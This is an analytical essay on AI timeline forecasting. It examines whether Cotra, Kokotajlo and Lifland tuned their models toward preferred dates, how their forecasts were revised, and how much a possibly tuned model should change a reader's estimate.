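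Two things weaken this. The November forecast was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer do much to change how AI turns out, and which might come before AGI. OpenAI also released GPT-3 in June, between the two forecasts. Kokotajlo could have concluded from GPT-3 that AI was close, and would then naturally have found Cotra's computation requirements too high. He did think they were much too high, and he worried that they would fall faster than she projected.

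There is other evidence that he took the model seriously. He had argued that people should derive their forecasts from versions of Cotra's framework with their own inputs, rather than average it with other methods. Someone who only wanted support for 2030 could have used the model without recommending it so strongly to people who would put in different numbers. Still, the input he most wanted to change was the computation requirement, which has the least data to support it.

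### Did social pressure fix Cotra's date?

No comparable list exists of what Cotra believed before she built her model. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that the model's probabilities in 2020 were close to her overall view at the time, and that other ways of thinking about the question hadn't given her much reason to disagree with it. She added that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. One would expect her view to match the model whether the model shaped her view or her view shaped the model.

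In a 2026 article on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributed Cotra's late date mainly to one badly estimated input, algorithmic progress. A commenter suggested instead that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have changed something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter described this as the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not as deceit.

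As evidence, the commenter pointed to Cotra's 2022 revision, which moved her median to about 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her. Cotra wrote that the change came largely from thinking and talking to people, not from events in the world. If so, the commenter saw no clear reason why it should have followed the mood. The commenter acknowledged that the timing weakens this argument, because the mood changed most when ChatGPT was released, after Cotra's revision.

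Alexander replied that he had considered the idea and now believed it less. Cotra had only one real study of algorithmic progress to work with, so she couldn't have changed that input much. Even if she had adjusted the study's rate upwards instead of downwards, the date would have been far too late. Most of her other inputs turned out to be about right. He also pointed out that anyone can make this accusation about any claim, and nobody can completely rule it out.

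He is right about the one input. With the study's own rate, the one-line formula still gives a date of about 2036. But Cotra could have chosen other inputs differently. Given the evidence available in 2020, different combinations of computation requirement and algorithmic progress gave dates from 2031 to 2048. The commenter similarly pointed out in reply that Cotra's 2022 revision contained about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date in 2020.

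The changes themselves were of different kinds:

- She corrected a factual estimate. A dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, which is worth about two years in the one-line formula.
- She lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting AI could quickly produce the rest.
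- She gave more weight to short horizons, since an AI that speeds up AI research might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person.
- She let research speed up as investment grew, and counted the help that earlier AI would give.
- She took account of two years in which deep learning had kept improving, faster than forecasters had expected on some benchmarks.

Only the first is a plain correction. The second partly changes what the date refers to, so the 2050 and 2040 medians aren't forecasts of quite the same event. Her chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and most of that increase depended on arguments she could in principle have thought of in 2020. That supports the commenter's claim about how much room she had, but it doesn't show that she used it to reach a date she had already settled on.

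One omission also makes it less likely that she followed the mood and then looked for reasons. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year. Someone looking for ways to get an earlier date would probably have started with the faster rate, because it would have brought the date forward and had published evidence behind it.

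Cotra discussed the pressures on her more openly than either side of the dispute did. She suspected that she was changing her mind too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of the people she spent time with expected AI soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have said the opposite. She also noticed that she spent much more time imagining worlds where AI moved fast than worlds where it moved slowly. Her account is good evidence that social pressure could have affected the 2022 revision, but by then the people around her were pushing towards earlier dates, and the charge about 2020 would require pressure towards later ones.

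Comments under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* contain some evidence of that. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took early dates seriously but wanted this kept confidential, because they feared persuading others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. Another complained that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, it gave all the prize money to essays arguing for later dates and lower risk.

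Others remembered things differently. An engineer on Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, wrote that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson spent the next year adding features, testing and collecting feedback, and had a nearly final report well before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy therefore doesn't seem to have held the report back until early dates became respectable. Cotra's report was also bold by most outsiders' standards. She had forecast a billion-dollar training run in 2025, while a group of forecasters with strong track records predicted in 2022 that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

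Cotra worked among some people who expected AI much sooner than she did and many who expected it much later or not at all. Social pressure could explain a median of 2035, 2050 or 2080 about equally well, so it is a poor explanation of the median she published. A better test would need early versions of her spreadsheet. If one gave 2035 and she then changed several inputs in the same week, the commenter would have a strong case.

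### The AI Futures Model and its later date

Correcting a model is a more direct test, because its builder has to choose between fixing a mistake and keeping a date. The AI Futures Project faced this choice in 2025 when it replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with the AI Futures Model.

The new model extends METR's trend as effective compute grows, until AI reaches the level of an automated coder. That growth depends on a company's computing power, its number of researchers, and how much AI helps them. The model then tracks the growth of AI's research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researchers in this too, the model estimates how quickly AI improves itself.

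Using Lifland's median inputs, AI Futures Project compared the two models' dates for a superhuman coder, the more demanding milestone of the old forecast. The time horizon extension method had given January 2027 on a superexponential curve and September 2028 on an exponential one. The new model gave December 2031, a delay of between three and five years. The group breaks down the five-year delay roughly as follows:

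| Change | Delay | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| New input values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year | 0.6 years from slower measured progress, the rest from new estimates |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Mistakes in the old model and a less optimistic formula |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | New projections |
| Research limited by computing power for experiments | 1 year | Something the old model left out |

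The largest delay came partly from a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that made research twice as fast also made software efficiency grow twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted, even though improvements get harder to find. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that makes research a million times faster would make very little progress if it arrived when algorithms were almost as good as they can get, but it would make a great deal of progress today.

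In the new model, research effort adds to a stock, and a tenfold gain in software efficiency requires a stock 10^β times as large. Suppose research effort has been growing at a steady rate and AI suddenly doubles the amount of effort. The stock eventually becomes about twice as large as it would have been, which makes efficiency higher by a factor of about 2^(1/β). After that, efficiency grows no faster than it did before the doubling, whereas in the old model its growth rate would have stayed higher permanently. The group estimates β from the history of AI since the 2010s.

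The old model also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder. About half of the error came from the bug that titotal's backcast revealed, and the other half from an optimistic choice of formula.

Little of the five years came from new data. The group writes that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. Even the 0.6 years from slower progress depended on the choice to use 80% time horizons in the model. The comparison leaves out how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done on 50% time horizons.

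### Two readings of the correction

The simplest reading is that the forecasters found mistakes and changed the date accordingly. They published the later date with an account of what they had got wrong, even though they had named their best-known work after 2027. The change led to headlines about an expert delaying the end of the world. A forecaster who worried that 2027 would pass uneventfully might have welcomed a later date, but that forecaster would already have had a change of mind.

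The less flattering reading is that Lifland's own forecast influenced which mistakes he and his colleagues found in the model. In April 2025 the model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own forecast was 2030. He thought the model probably had faults he hadn't found, and he gave some weight to other methods that pointed to later dates. When he and his colleagues rebuilt the model, all four groups of changes in the table moved its date later, the direction he already favored. Someone who thinks a date is too early will look hardest for mistakes that made it too early, and will find more of those.

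Several facts count against this second reading. An outside critic found one of the mistakes, and the error about diminishing returns is real whatever date anyone prefers. The new model's forecast also went well past 2030. Someone working back to a familiar date would have stopped revising the model once it produced that date, but Lifland's new date for a superhuman coder was almost two years later than his April date.

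But his own views had changed in the meantime. He moved his median for AGI to 2033 in July and to 2035 in November, and he attributes the November change to intermediate results from the new model. He was therefore seeing dates while the model was still being built, and his beliefs and its output were changing together. Nobody outside the group can tell how much each affected the other. A dated log of changes to the model, with the output before and after each one, would have let them tell.

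The gap in April 2025 is also useful evidence. Lifland published a model whose forecast differed from his own by more than a year, when he could have removed the gap by changing a few uncertain inputs. He accounted for his doubts in a separate published all-things-considered forecast, which is a forecaster's final view after adjusting for whatever the model leaves out.

### How far each forecaster followed the model

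Lifland also adjusted the new model's output. With his inputs, it gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, and he moved this to mid-2032. He again allowed for unknown mistakes, though less than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress in a way the model didn't include. He moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

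For AGI, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction. By January 2026 his forecast was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to better hardware and to the wider economy. These reasons are sensible, but they are no easier to check than the inputs. Lifland says he made the 2025 adjustment partly on instinct and is glad he did, because 2030 now looks more accurate to him than December 2028. The evidence for that is mostly the new model, which he also built, so it isn't independent.

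Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that the model clashed with his intuitions and that the intuitions were probably wrong. He said he was "mostly just going with what the model says", though he still found it hard to believe that an automated coder was more than five years away, given how much had changed in the previous five. He kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

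This is the clearest case of a forecaster deferring to a model over his own intuition, but it didn't change his date by many years. He intuitively expected events to follow *AI 2027*, perhaps taking a year or two longer. In that scenario a company automates its programming in March 2027, so his intuitive date was between early 2028 and early 2029. His median for the automated coder after deferring to the model was late 2029.

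The model Kokotajlo deferred to also depended heavily on his own judgment. He preferred a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds. He reported that switching to an exponential curve, with his other inputs unchanged, would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time of the most recent AI systems, the exponential curve gave 2030. His choice of curve could therefore shift the model's date by up to five years, more than the roughly one year by which he changed his own date in response to the model.

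### The revision of early 2026

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved Lifland's from early 2032, slightly earlier than the figure he had published in December, to mid-2030. Both forecasters also moved their AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier.

Much of the reason was new data. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and the group added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The group also mentioned the commercial success of coding agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.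 Some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated AI research even sooner than the group did, which the group counted as weak evidence.

One change was a pure judgment. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement connects the quality of that system to the time horizon AI would need before a company could replace its programmers. His impression that AI was closer than he had thought directly changed the input that determines the forecast date.

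In a rough calculation using a plain exponential curve from GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 26 minutes, reaching three years of work takes almost 14 doublings, or 76 months with a doubling time of 5.5 months. Reaching one year takes just over 12 doublings, or 49 months with a doubling time of 4 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 18 to 21 of the 27 months saved, depending on which change comes first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. The group's superexponential curve would give different figures, but the measured doubling time probably still accounts for most of the change. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, even though the update lists no change to his requirement. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* later reduced the model's dependence on the requirement by adding two other ways to estimate the automated coder's date.

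Kokotajlo had also written in December that he would move to earlier dates if benchmark trends kept up their pace, though he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely. The trends kept up, and he moved his dates earlier. Because he had named the test before seeing the result, it is hard to argue that he went looking for evidence to justify an earlier date.

But in the same December post he mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates, and said he expected to move his forecast earlier within a few months. If a forecaster can predict which way his next revision will go, his published date doesn't fully express what he believes. The reasons given for the 2026 revision are public and mostly good, but he already held some of the belief behind it before the data arrived.

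## Deciding what the model is for: a date, a bound or an explanation

Readers who plan around a published date need it to be based on more than the forecaster's hunch. It is less demanding to use a model to put rough limits on how late AI is likely to arrive, or to set out the reasoning behind a judgment so that other people can argue with it. Tuning a model harms each of these uses differently, and its defenders often answer criticism of one use by pointing to another.

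### Computation and watts

The best-known criticism of the dates is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters from 1988 to 2020. Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Researchers need less computing power as their knowledge grows, so the growing supply will eventually be enough, but nobody can tell when from the supply alone.

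Forecasters hoped biology would help them draw the missing line. Yudkowsky replies that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that neither is a guide to the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People reject that argument because they know how different food and electricity are. He thinks they accept the same argument about computation only because they know so little about how brains or future AI systems use it.

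In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky says he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and were only now getting close to the brain's. He thinks computation does have this kind of record. Astral Codex Ten likewise credits Cotra's report with getting the importance of scale right and predicting the AI boom. This evidence shows that more computation makes AI better, but not that transformative AI needs about as much computation as a brain uses, or any particular multiple of that amount.

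Yudkowsky also doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could stand in for new ideas. He calculated that, at Cotra's rate, methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods should then have been able to match any 2021 AI with 50 times the computation, yet in 2006 they could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. Cotra replied in the comments that her computation requirement for a given year assumes a strong team with a few years and as much money as it wants. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, several years earlier with significantly more computation. Her definition makes a steady rate more believable but harder to test, because nobody has ever given a team that much money.

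### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also objects to where the dates fall. He cites a rule attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years ahead. Cotra's median, in 2020, was 2050, which fits the rule. When the Open Philanthropy character in the dialogue mentions the rate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky's character says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model arrive at 30 years so exactly. Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate with the same 30-year gap, and that it will be "exactly as informative" as Cotra's.

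Kokotajlo and Adam Shimi disagreed in the comments about what this meant. Kokotajlo read it as a charge that the model had enough free parameters to give many dates and was tuned to one of them through unconscious bias, with Platt's law as evidence of the bias. Shimi thought the law was almost the least important thing in the essay. He pointed out that the other character scolds Yudkowsky's character for the joke about parameters, and that the main argument would be the same if nobody had ever forecast AI 30 years ahead.

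Shimi is right about the main argument, which is about relevance. If Cotra could prove that she had fixed every input before seeing a date, the suspicion about 30 years would disappear, but the objection about watts would be as strong as before. Evidence about how she chose her inputs therefore can't answer the main argument.

Platt's law supports the charge that timeline models are tuned, but the law is doubtful. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply fitted a line to past forecasts, and the line put AI more than 30 years away. When the commenter dropped all forecasts later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years away. Karnofsky's median was about 40 years away, and he knew several people who had drawn on Cotra's analysis and expected AI within 15 years.

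Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast, the essay's first example of failure, may not have failed either. Readers of the essay questioned 2010, the date usually given for it. Moravec had expected $10 million supercomputers to have enough computing power before 2010, but $1,000 personal computers to take until 2030. A page heading in his book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", points to 2028.

Cotra's 2022 revision of her model put the median 18 years away, down from 30. When John Crox updated only the growth rates in Davidson's model in 2025, it gave late 2034, about ten years away. So the method doesn't always give a date the same comfortable distance away.

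*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts the shorter forecasts of recent years as a win for Yudkowsky, who had expected AI well before 2050. In his dialogue, though, he keeps that expectation separate from his attack on the method. The Open Philanthropy character objects that he can't call the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. He grants that the objection has some merit, but answers that the method gives very little information about when AI will arrive, and that his own picture of AI happens to imply an earlier date. If AI does arrive early, that will support his picture of AI, which he declined to turn into a median, but it won't show that the method was worthless.

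### Using the model as a bound

In his Cold Takes post on bounding, Karnofsky acknowledges several reasons not to read Cotra's model as predicting a date for transformative AI. He says that developers almost certainly won't build it by the brute-force training Cotra described, that computation probably isn't the only obstacle, and that the model leaves out factors that are bound to matter. Climate modelers try to include every major influence on temperature, and he doesn't think Cotra's model comes close to doing that for AI.

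He uses it as a soft upper bound. By the time a developer can afford the expensive route, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. This avoids much of the argument about watts, because the bound only requires that AI can somehow be built with that much computation, whether or not it uses computation the way a brain does.

Yudkowsky suspected that if developers scaled up the exact GPT design, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work. Much larger models with similar designs have since far surpassed GPT-3, which favors Karnofsky's view. But their developers also changed the training methods, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's claim directly.

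A shortage of training data could also invalidate the bound. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply said it was lucky that people had already written the text language models learn from, and doubted that anyone knew what data would teach an AI the harder skills. Another commenter answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to produce data. That would solve the problem only if the company knew what data to ask for.

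### Does the bound depend on the inputs?

Karnofsky gave probabilities for three dates and, like Cotra with her weights, said how far a reasonable person could depart from them. The simplified version of Cotra's model, with a bell curve for each anchor, can test whether other inputs would push the answer outside his ranges:

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's probability | At least 10% | 50% | 67% |
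| Range he could sympathize with | 10–50% | 25–75% | 33–90% |
| Cotra's settings | 19% | 64% | 75% |
| Requirement halves every 36 months on every anchor | 18% | 62% | 75% |
| Requirement halves every 7.5 months on every anchor | 29% | 64% | 75% |
| A third on the long horizon or cheaper, evolution at 57% | 8% | 38% | 53% |
| "None of these" at 50% | 11% | 36% | 42% |
| Price of computation stops falling after 2025 | 12% | 28% | 32% |
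| Both of the last two changes | 7% | 15% | 18% |

The bound holds up fairly well. The speed of algorithmic progress made a large difference in the one-line formula, but it hardly affects the 2060 figure, because most of the anchors have reached their ceilings by then. A large pessimistic change to the weights or the price trend alone still leaves that figure inside Karnofsky's range. A modeler would have to combine two such changes to break the bound.

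The bound is robust partly because it is loose. People at opposite ends of a range from 25% to 75% would make very different plans. The bound also depends on computation getting cheaper and on at least one anchor being high enough. But a reader can judge those two assumptions without settling horizon lengths or the number of parameters in a brain-sized network.

Karnofsky's limits on early dates have much weaker support. An estimate of when an expensive route will become affordable can't show that nobody will find a cheaper one first. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, mainly because every argument he had heard for that view needed several uncertain things to go right. By early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both had median dates for AGI before 2036. They had five more years of evidence, but the bound had never ruled out their view.

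Turning the bound into a forecast also requires judgment. Karnofsky wrote that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a 60% to 65% chance, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the burden of proof was on people who expect AI. His reply also quotes Cotra as saying that her probabilities should in principle be too low, since they cover only one route to AI. She nevertheless treated them as a rough central estimate after weighing what she called "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" in her head, a step that nothing in her spreadsheet constrains.

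Karnofsky says the bound is mainly for people who assume that transformative AI is nowhere close. He doesn't think it gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds a reason to change their minds. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay even saw the familiar 30-year median as an advantage, because a report with weights tuned to produce a respectable-sounding date could persuade skeptics to take earlier dates seriously too. This may well be true, but it only defends the report as persuasion. If a builder picks a median because the audience will accept it, the median reflects what the audience already finds plausible.

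### The model without its anchors

Kokotajlo also keeps Cotra's model, but he replaces its six anchors with his own probability distribution over the computation needed, as he explained in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The anchors inform his distribution, along with other things. He thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with the methods of 2020, and he reported that Cotra gave that claim about a 50% chance.

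Shimi replied that this doesn't avoid Yudkowsky's objection, because somebody still has to know how much computation AI will need, and Kokotajlo had replaced a doubtful source for that number with his own judgment. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* similarly calls this number the hard part of the problem and asks what Cotra's model contributes once a user supplies it.

The model helps by converting a belief about computation into a belief about dates, which people do badly in their heads. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10^23. Closing that gap takes until 2041 if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but only until late 2031 at the measured rate of 10.7-fold. Two people who agree on 10^35 can therefore still differ by ten years on the date, and the calculation shows that their disagreement is about growth rates. Used like this, the model can't confirm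 Kokotajlo's requirement, but it can show whether that requirement is consistent with the date he believes.

### An explanation of a judgment

The critic who complained in June 2025 that the *AI 2027* forecasters had tuned their technical details was objecting to how the forecast was labeled. The critic gave real weight to the forecasters' intuitions because they had a good record of predicting AI. But the critic considered a result that capable people feel is about right, and can find curves to match, "a completely different kind of evidence" from a measured trend that leads there. The critic had never relied on the technical part, but thought readers who took it for plain extrapolation had reason to feel let down.

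Another participant in the discussion defended the forecast as a consistency check. This participant said the authors had general arguments that AI might soon matter enormously, wrote down concrete scenarios, and then used the models to check that those scenarios didn't require a huge break from existing trends. In this view, nobody should have expected a simple extrapolation to produce the whole worldview. The critic answered that a forecaster who sets enough parameters by hand can make almost any worldview pass such a check.

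The critic was right that this check was lenient. A forecaster choosing among titotal's six curves could have passed a scenario set in almost any year from 2026 on. But a simpler calculation makes the check much stricter. The fictional company in *AI 2027* automates programming 23 months after the scenario's publication. Reaching Jurkovic's time-horizon threshold by then takes about 10 doublings, or one every 2.3 months on average. Reaching Lifland's takes about 16, or one every 1.4 months. METR had measured a doubling time of 7 months over its whole record and 3.5 months since 2024. Even allowing for better unreleased models, the scenario required progress to become much faster than METR's trend. The authors had arguments for expecting that, and the calculation shows that those are the arguments to examine.

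The critic considered METR's trend better evidence because it doesn't come from anyone's intuitions about the date. The defender replied that the trend isn't enough on its own either. METR's tasks are well specified and easy to check, and someone who measured time horizons in forecasting, writing or graphic design would get very different curves. Going from "AI can do a year-long software project" to "AI can automate AI research" also takes a lot of judgment. This is true, but that judgment enters at one visible step after the measurement, so a reader can accept the trend and still reject the step.

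If a model is meant to explain its author's judgment, agreeing with the author isn't a flaw. The author can still fail by presenting the wrong reasons. The forecasters, for example, published a curve fitted to benchmark scores but ran the simulation on dates they had chosen themselves. Lifland accepted that they hadn't stated prominently enough in the write-up how much depended on judgment, and he considered adding a disclaimer. He hesitated because he thought it might lead some readers to dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted this could be motivated reasoning. He also pointed out that the page showed three forecasts side by side, including FutureSearch's much later one, so readers should have seen that the inputs mattered.

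Many readers seem to have thought that the models generated the story. One commenter reported that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn otherwise. Yudkowsky had warned about this effect in 2021. He expected a long report full of alternative calculations and careful caveats to make readers trust the number more.

A forecaster can also explain the possibilities without giving a number. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* described being asked in 2015 to estimate the 2025 market for carbon fiber in cars. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter explained this at the start of the report, left the estimate out, and gave readers a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond. The commenter also admired the *AI 2027* team's openness about the limits of its approach.

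### The least bad model

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended publication differently. They thought theirs was the "least bad" model of AI timelines available, and that publishing it let people see where the dates came from and improve on them, as titotal's critique did. The AI Futures Project paid him $500 for the mistakes he found. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz added that most claims about the future of AI would do far worse under the same scrutiny, because a critic would very quickly reach a number that somebody had made up.

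This is a good reason to publish a model but a much weaker reason to believe it. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the critique, one participant gave two examples of models that were worse than no model. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. *Growth in a Time of Debt* helped politicians justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Either might have been the best formal model available at the time. Another participant replied that a gut judgment is also a kind of model and has to be held to the same comparison. So a model has to do better than a forecaster's plain guess, not just better than other formal models.

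### Acting on a flawed model

titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) ends with an objection to how people use such forecasts. He doesn't mind rough models or science fiction about AI. What he most objects to is people "taking shoddy toy models seriously" and basing life decisions on them, which he says he has seen happen with *AI 2027*. He advises people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid anything that would blow up in their faces if they turned out to be badly wrong.

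A writer who works on AI governance accepted much of the technical criticism in a published response. The writer had already set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero when experimenting with the code. But the writer argued that most people do nothing about AI, and that this is also a bet. To the writer, saving less for a few years or putting off having children seemed a reasonable hedge against AI that could transform the world within one's lifetime.

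The writer also doubted that robust plans exist in AI policy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to work with the current administration immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between these plans could work poorly in both cases. If so, even rough evidence about which future is more likely is useful. The writer granted that false alarms might harm governance more than missed warnings, which would weaken the case for acting early.

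The response shows that people need probabilities to make such choices, but not that a particular model's probabilities are good enough. How good they have to be depends on the decision. Suppose one plan succeeds only if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, another succeeds only if one doesn't, and success with the first is worth three times as much. The first plan is then better if the probability of arrival by that date is above 25%. Lifland's updated models gave 25% to 40%, but the figure could fall below 25% for someone who rejects inherently superexponential growth. The choice of plan could therefore depend on the shape of the curve, which is the part of the model with the least supporting data. If success with the first plan were worth 20 times as much, that plan would be better at any probability above 5%, and the dispute about the curve wouldn't affect the choice.

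Karnofsky shifts his forecasts later because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect AI soon. A reader of his reply argued that when the question is what to do, the burden should probably fall on those who want to wait, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. Another commenter agreed, and often acts as though 10 to 15 years remain, partly because work done now would matter most in that case. Someone who reasons this way can accept Karnofsky's median of 2060 and still plan for the 2030s.

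## Working out how far a tuned model should change your mind

Suppose a reader thinks early AI is 50% likely and then sees a new model that forecasts it. The reader should stay at 50% if the author would have published an early date whatever the truth was, but should raise that estimate if the author might easily have published a late date instead. A short calculation covers the cases in between.

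### What an expected answer is worth

Call AI early if it arrives before a chosen year, such as 2035, and late if it doesn't. The author expects early AI. An untuned model gives "early" with probability 0.8 if AI will be early and 0.3 if it will be late, so it is informative but often wrong. With probability q, the author tunes the model until it gives "early". The reader needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

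likelihood ratio = (q + 0.8(1 − q)) / (q + 0.3(1 − q))

The reader multiplies their odds of early AI by this ratio. If they start at 50%, their odds are 1 to 1, and a ratio of 2.67 raises them to 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%.

| Chance of tuning (q) | Chance of "early" if AI will be early | Chance of "early" if AI will be late | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
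| 0.2 | 84% | 44% | 1.91 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 65% | 1.38 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 93% | 1.05 | 51% |

Even a one-in-five chance of tuning reduces the reader's move by almost a third. The reader doesn't have to know whether the author tuned the model, because q can also represent the reader's uncertainty about this. Someone who thinks half of authors always tune and the other half never do should set q to 0.5.

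The ratio also depends on the 0.8 and 0.3. If the author's guesses about the inputs are unrelated to the truth, an untuned model might give "early" half the time in either case. The ratio is then 1 for every value of q.

### An answer the author didn't want

In this setup, the same author publishes a late date only when they didn't tune, so the probability of a late date is 0.7(1 − q) if AI will be late and 0.2(1 − q) if AI will be early. The (1 − q) cancels, so the ratio is 3.5 in favor of late AI whatever q is, and a reader who started at 50% on early AI should drop to 22%. Tuning only makes late dates rarer. Starting from even odds, the probability of a late date is 45% if the author never tunes and 4.5% if the author tunes nine times out of ten. An unwelcome result, such as the later date that Kokotajlo accepted against his intuition, therefore deserves more weight than a welcome one.

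This assumes that q is the same whether AI will be early or late, which may not be true. Suppose the author draws fresh inputs up to three times and stops at the first "early". The author gets "early" 99% of the time if AI will be early and 66% if it will be late, a ratio of 1.5. With up to ten tries, the ratio falls to 1.03. But if all three tries give "late", the ratio in favor of late AI is 43. An author who tried hard to reach a date and couldn't has produced much stronger evidence than one who ran the model once, provided the author reports the failed attempts.

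The dependence can also be reversed. An author who expects early AI may tune more if progress is slow, because there is more to explain away. Let q be 0.5 if AI will be early and 0.9 if it will be late. The ratio for an "early" result is then 0.97, so that result counts very slightly against early AI. A "late" result raises the reader's probability of early AI from 50% to 59%, because it shows that the author wasn't tuning, and in this example authors tune less when AI is close. Few real cases are likely to be this odd, but the example shows that the 3.5 doesn't always hold.

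### Counting one opinion twice

All of these ratios measure what the model adds for a reader who already knows the author's opinion, which is itself evidence. Suppose forecasters like this author expect early AI 70% of the time when it is coming early and 40% when it isn't. The opinion then has a ratio of 1.75, which raises the reader's probability of early AI from 50% to 64%. A model with a q of 0.9 should then raise it only to 65%. A reader who treats the model as untuned reaches 82%, mostly by counting the author's opinion twice.

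Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, illustrate the mistake of counting evidence twice with a detective who finds an earring and some hair at a crime scene and concludes that a rich visitor is the most likely murderer. The detective can't then cite the earring and the hair as further evidence against her, because they are the reason she is the main suspect. When two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied together. Counting one piece twice squares its ratio, so evidence that should triple the odds multiplies them by nine.

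A reader who hasn't heard the author's opinion can learn it from a tuned model, and should then change their mind as much as the opinion justifies. In the example that is 64%, the same as if the author had just stated the opinion.

Several models make the mistake easier. Imagine three authors who talk to each other and share an opinion. With probability q they all tune to it, and otherwise none of them does. All three models give "early", and the reader starts at 50%:

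| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 58% | 51% |
| Three models, each author tuning or not independently | 73% | 54% |
| Three models, all tuned to one opinion or none tuned | 60% | 51% |
| Three models, if the reader ignores tuning | 95% | 95% |

When a shared opinion very probably shaped all three models, the second and third add almost no evidence beyond the first. Forecasters in this field do influence each other. Lifland, for example, attributed part of a change in his median to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

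Different models can depend on the same data as well as the same opinions. The *AI 2027* forecast and the AI Futures Model both extend METR's time-horizon trend, so a flaw in METR's measurements would move both forecast dates in the same direction. A reader who has already drawn a conclusion from that trend should count only what each model adds to the trend as new evidence.

### When tuning improves a forecast

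Authors can still reasonably use intuition. Suppose an author's intuition gives 2030, the untuned model gives 2040, each is typically off by ten years, and their errors are independent. The average, 2035, is typically off by only about seven years, so an author who tunes the model until it gives 2035 has published a better forecast than either one alone.

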